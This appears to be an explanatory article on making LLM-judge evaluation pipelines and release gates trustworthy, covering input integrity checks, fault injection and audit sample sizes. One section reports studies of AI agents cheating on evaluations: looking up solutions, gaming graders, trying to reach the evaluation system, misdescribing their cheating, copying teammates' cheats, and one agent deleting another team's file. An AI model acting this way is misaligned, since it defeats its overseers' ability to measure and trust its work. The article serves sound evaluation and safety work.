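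MagicSchool records split verdicts for lower-priority review. But each panel stops at the first passing verdict, so if the first run wrongly passes an output, no disagreement is recorded. Rohlfs and colleagues say this rule would be wrong for live moderation, which MagicSchool handles separately. It would also be a poor choice for a release gate meant to stop dangerous models, where one failing verdict should be enough to send an output to a person.

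The team wrote 570 test cases with blatant failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, to check whether the judges still caught serious failures after the changes. Every judge caught all of its cases. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 73.5% for the judge with 12 cases and 95.4% for the judge with 79.

This is a useful regression test. It led the team to reject a student-safety rubric that passed a reply ignoring a pupil's distress. But it provides little evidence of how often the judges catch real failures, because the team dropped borderline cases and kept only those that several LLM judges also recognised as failures. The team also rejected any configuration of its four most critical judges that missed a case, so their perfect scores were a condition of selection, which the lower bounds don't account for.

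Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 2,482 test replies, and 12 of the 21 judges use the same model, so self-preference could be hiding some failures. Many of the judges see only the reply, which saves money but means they can't tell when a cheerful reply has ignored a pupil's mention of self-harm.

### Judging a blank page

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), Xia, Lu and colleagues found a pipeline that accidentally lost evidence. Its judges assessed individual steps taken by AI agents, which often act through tool calls (structured commands that look something up or change a record). A program called a renderer converted each agent's log into text for the judge, but it copied only the messages and left out every tool call, and 53 of the 60 steps under assessment came out blank.

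The pipeline's integrity check still passed. It compared each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, with one recorded earlier. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since then, so a file that was wrong from the start would still pass.

Xia and colleagues restored the calls and compared the verdicts of five judges on 30 wrong steps and 30 correct ones. The judges saw the record up to the step in question, and a flag counted only if two runs both called the step wrong. Youden's J follows from the counts:

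| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, calls missing → restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing → restored | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 0.07 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −0.03 → 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 0.03 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 0.13 → 0.40 |

With so few steps, the exact values are uncertain, but every judge did better with the calls restored. Opus usually answered that it couldn't decide about blank steps, and the pipeline counted those answers as "no error". The two GPT models and Qwen flagged many blank steps whether or not the agent had acted correctly. Their sensitivity was slightly higher on the broken input, so an evaluator who tested them only on known errors would have preferred the broken input.

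The pipeline was built to measure how much it helps a judge to see what happened after a step, and the omission also distorted that measurement. Before the repair, showing Opus the rest of the record added 13 more flags on wrong steps than on correct ones. After the repair, the difference was only 2.

A developer can measure how much a piece of evidence matters by running the same judge with and without it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a "blind" judge, which sees an output and a list of defect types, with an "informed" judge, which also sees the material the output must conform to.

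### Four checks on the judge's input

Xia and colleagues propose four tests that need no calls to a live judge:

1. **Does the required content survive?** The tester gives the renderer a message with no text, only a tool call, and compares the result with the original record. The tester also confirms that information the judge must not see, such as the human label, is absent.
2. **Does the checking code cover every rule?** The tester breaks each rule on purpose. In this pipeline, two separately written checkers confirmed that every tool call had a result but not that every result had a call, so both accepted an invented result. One of them also compared a text's hash with a second hash of the same text, which could never reveal a change.
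3. **Does a failed check stop the pipeline?** The tester makes a check fail and tries to continue. Here, the program that builds the files stopped with an error, but later steps still delivered its faulty file.
4. **Does the judge read the file that passed?** The tester changes a file after its last check. The original pipeline delivered the changed version.

The team then introduced 19 faults and replaced the judge with a recording program. Stopping at any failed check blocked 11 of them. Checking the files again before use blocked four more, and matching every result to a call blocked another three. The remaining fault was an outdated script that never ran.

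The controls blocked 18 of 19 faults, which shows that they work as designed. We can't infer from this how many unknown faults they would catch, because the team knew the code when it wrote the faults and tested only one pipeline. A change to a file's line endings, which was not among the 19, would still get through if it happened before the files were copied for the judge. Recording exact hashes when the files are first built should fix this, but the team has not tested it.

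### When the tested agent cheats

Complete evidence can still mislead a judge if the agent cheated to get its result. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

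Checking the answer with ordinary code doesn't solve this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% without cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

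Asking the agent about its own behaviour doesn't work well either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks, and when asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI used an LLM to search the transcripts and treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its own transcript tool found, but it also warns that the tool may miss some. In one AISI test that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation system. An agent that succeeded might be able to alter the evidence of its cheating.

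A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat if they see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, compared with 94% when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. A pipeline that lets agents share their work should therefore remove rejected solutions from the shared record, as well as marking them as failures.

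### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether a task suits automatic grading and to weigh LLM judges against rule-based graders. It recommends validating judges, and any LLM that scans for cheating, against human labels on a representative sample. It also recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or unusual runs. Reading those runs is a good way to find bugs, but the defects a judge missed are among the runs it passed.

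The guidance does not cover red-team tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents or the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It therefore offers little help with the release decision.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for comment in January 2026, with voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. A second NIST draft for comment, published in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

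### A release gate built from these parts

A better release gate would start with deterministic checks, ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Code can confirm that a reply is complete, that a quoted price matches the cart and that every tool result has a call. Judges can be bad at such checks. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35 truncated replies slightly higher for completeness than 365 untruncated ones from the same model (0.807 against 0.781). Truncation wasn't random, so other differences between the replies may explain this.

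The gate would then store the agent's full record as evidence where the agent can't change it. It would hash the judge's files when it builds them and check the hashes when the judge reads them. It would stop the process if evidence were missing, and it would send a "cannot decide" from the judge to a person instead of counting it as a pass.

The judge would only return a verdict, and separate code would apply the release rule. A prompt injection could then change a verdict but not delete a file or approve a release. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the judge retrieves documents and inspects the agent's workspace before it decides. Such a judge could have checked the coffee orders against the cart. Giving it read-only access to a sealed copy of the workspace would keep most of that benefit, but a candidate could still mislead it about where to look.

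People would audit random samples of both flags and passes. Auditing flags measures precision and would quickly expose a faulty upgrade like the one at MagicSchool. The only way to find problems that both the judge and the code missed is to audit the passes.

### How many passes to audit

If a share m of the passed outputs is defective, the chance of finding no defects in n random passes is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

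m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean passes, this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. At five minutes per transcript, the audit would take 25 hours. Tighter bounds need much larger samples:

| Upper bound on defective passes | Audit size if no defects are allowed | Audit size if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Allowing one defect requires reading more passes but makes the audit less likely to stop a good release. If 0.1% of passes are defective, an audit of 299 passes that allows no defects would stop the release 26% of the time, while an audit of 473 that allows one would stop it 8% of the time.

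The 1% bound limits the share of passed outputs that are defective, but the gate could still miss a much larger share of all defects. Suppose the gate flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and 100 of those flags are correct. If 1% of the 9,800 passed outputs are also defective, the gate has missed 98 of 198 defects, or nearly half, despite a clean audit.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every defect. When two reviewers checked 80 conversations in the coffee study, one flagged 15 and the other only 9. If reviewers catch 60% of defects, the bound for 300 clean passes rises from 1% to 1.7%.

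Random sampling is weak for rare cases too. If only 5% of passes involve allergies, an audit of 300 would include about 15 of them. Finding no defects in those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% on their defect rate, so high-risk cases need their own sample. An attack that appears once in 10,000 passes would have only a 3% chance of being in the audit, so the gate still needs deliberate attack tests.

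The stop rule has to be set before the audit starts. It would block the release if a required check fails, evidence is missing or the audit finds more defects than allowed, and any change to the judge would require a new audit. The rule also has to limit retries. If slightly more than 1% of passes are defective, each audit of 299 passes has about a 5% chance of finding no defects, so a developer who could run the audit five times would have a 23% chance of getting at least one such result.

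| Part of the gate | Tested | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | Matching tool results to calls, in three fault cases | Comparing orders with the cart at every turn |
| Sealed evidence | Rechecking files after copying, in one pipeline | Recording exact hashes when the files are built |
| Judge without power to act | No direct test in these studies | Read-only access to a sealed copy |
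| Random human audits | Ameur and colleagues' simulations | Auditing passes before each release |
| Stop rule | Stopping after a failed check | Stopping after a failed audit, with limited retries |

None of these studies tested the whole gate. Xia and colleagues plan to try their four input checks on two other pipelines, where an assessor who hasn't seen the checking code will decide what counts as a fault.
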